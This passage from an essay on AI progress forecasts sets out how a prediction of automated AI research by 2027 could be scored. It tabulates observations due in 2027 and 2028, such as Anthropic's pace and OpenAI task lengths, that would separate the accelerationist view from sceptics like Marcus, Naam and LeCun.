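The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If 2027 ends without automated research, the forecasters could blame any pause. To prevent this, they would need to say beforehand how long a pause must last, and at how many companies, to count as a substantial slowdown.

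### Observations that would separate the views

Some results due in 2027 and 2028 would support one view much more than another.

| Observation | Result expected if progress is accelerating | Result expected if the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of progress in late 2027 | well above twice the old rate | back near the old rate |
| Length of OpenAI's real tasks with 80% success, end of 2027 | several hours | still under an hour |
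| AI-designed evaluations in METR's test | researchers adopt them | researchers still find them useless |
| Main ideas behind new models | mostly from AI | mostly from people |
| OpenAI's automated researcher, March 2028 | runs whole projects with little direction | still needs close supervision |

Anthropic's pace is the best test of whether the acceleration compounds. A steady doubling would not fully support either side, because it would confirm that AI speeds up research without showing that the speedup compounds. For the test to work, Anthropic would have to publish more than it did in November, since outsiders can't otherwise tell a lasting change from the effect of one large training run.

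The 80% figure tests Marcus's objection and Naam's most directly, provided OpenAI gives every new model the same sample of tasks.

None of these results would settle LeCun's argument, because AI could automate AI research without understanding the physical world in his sense. Robots would provide a better test. If machines built on language models worked for months in unfamiliar homes with few failures, he would have to explain how they learned to do it. If a different kind of model did so first, with much less training data, his case would be much stronger.
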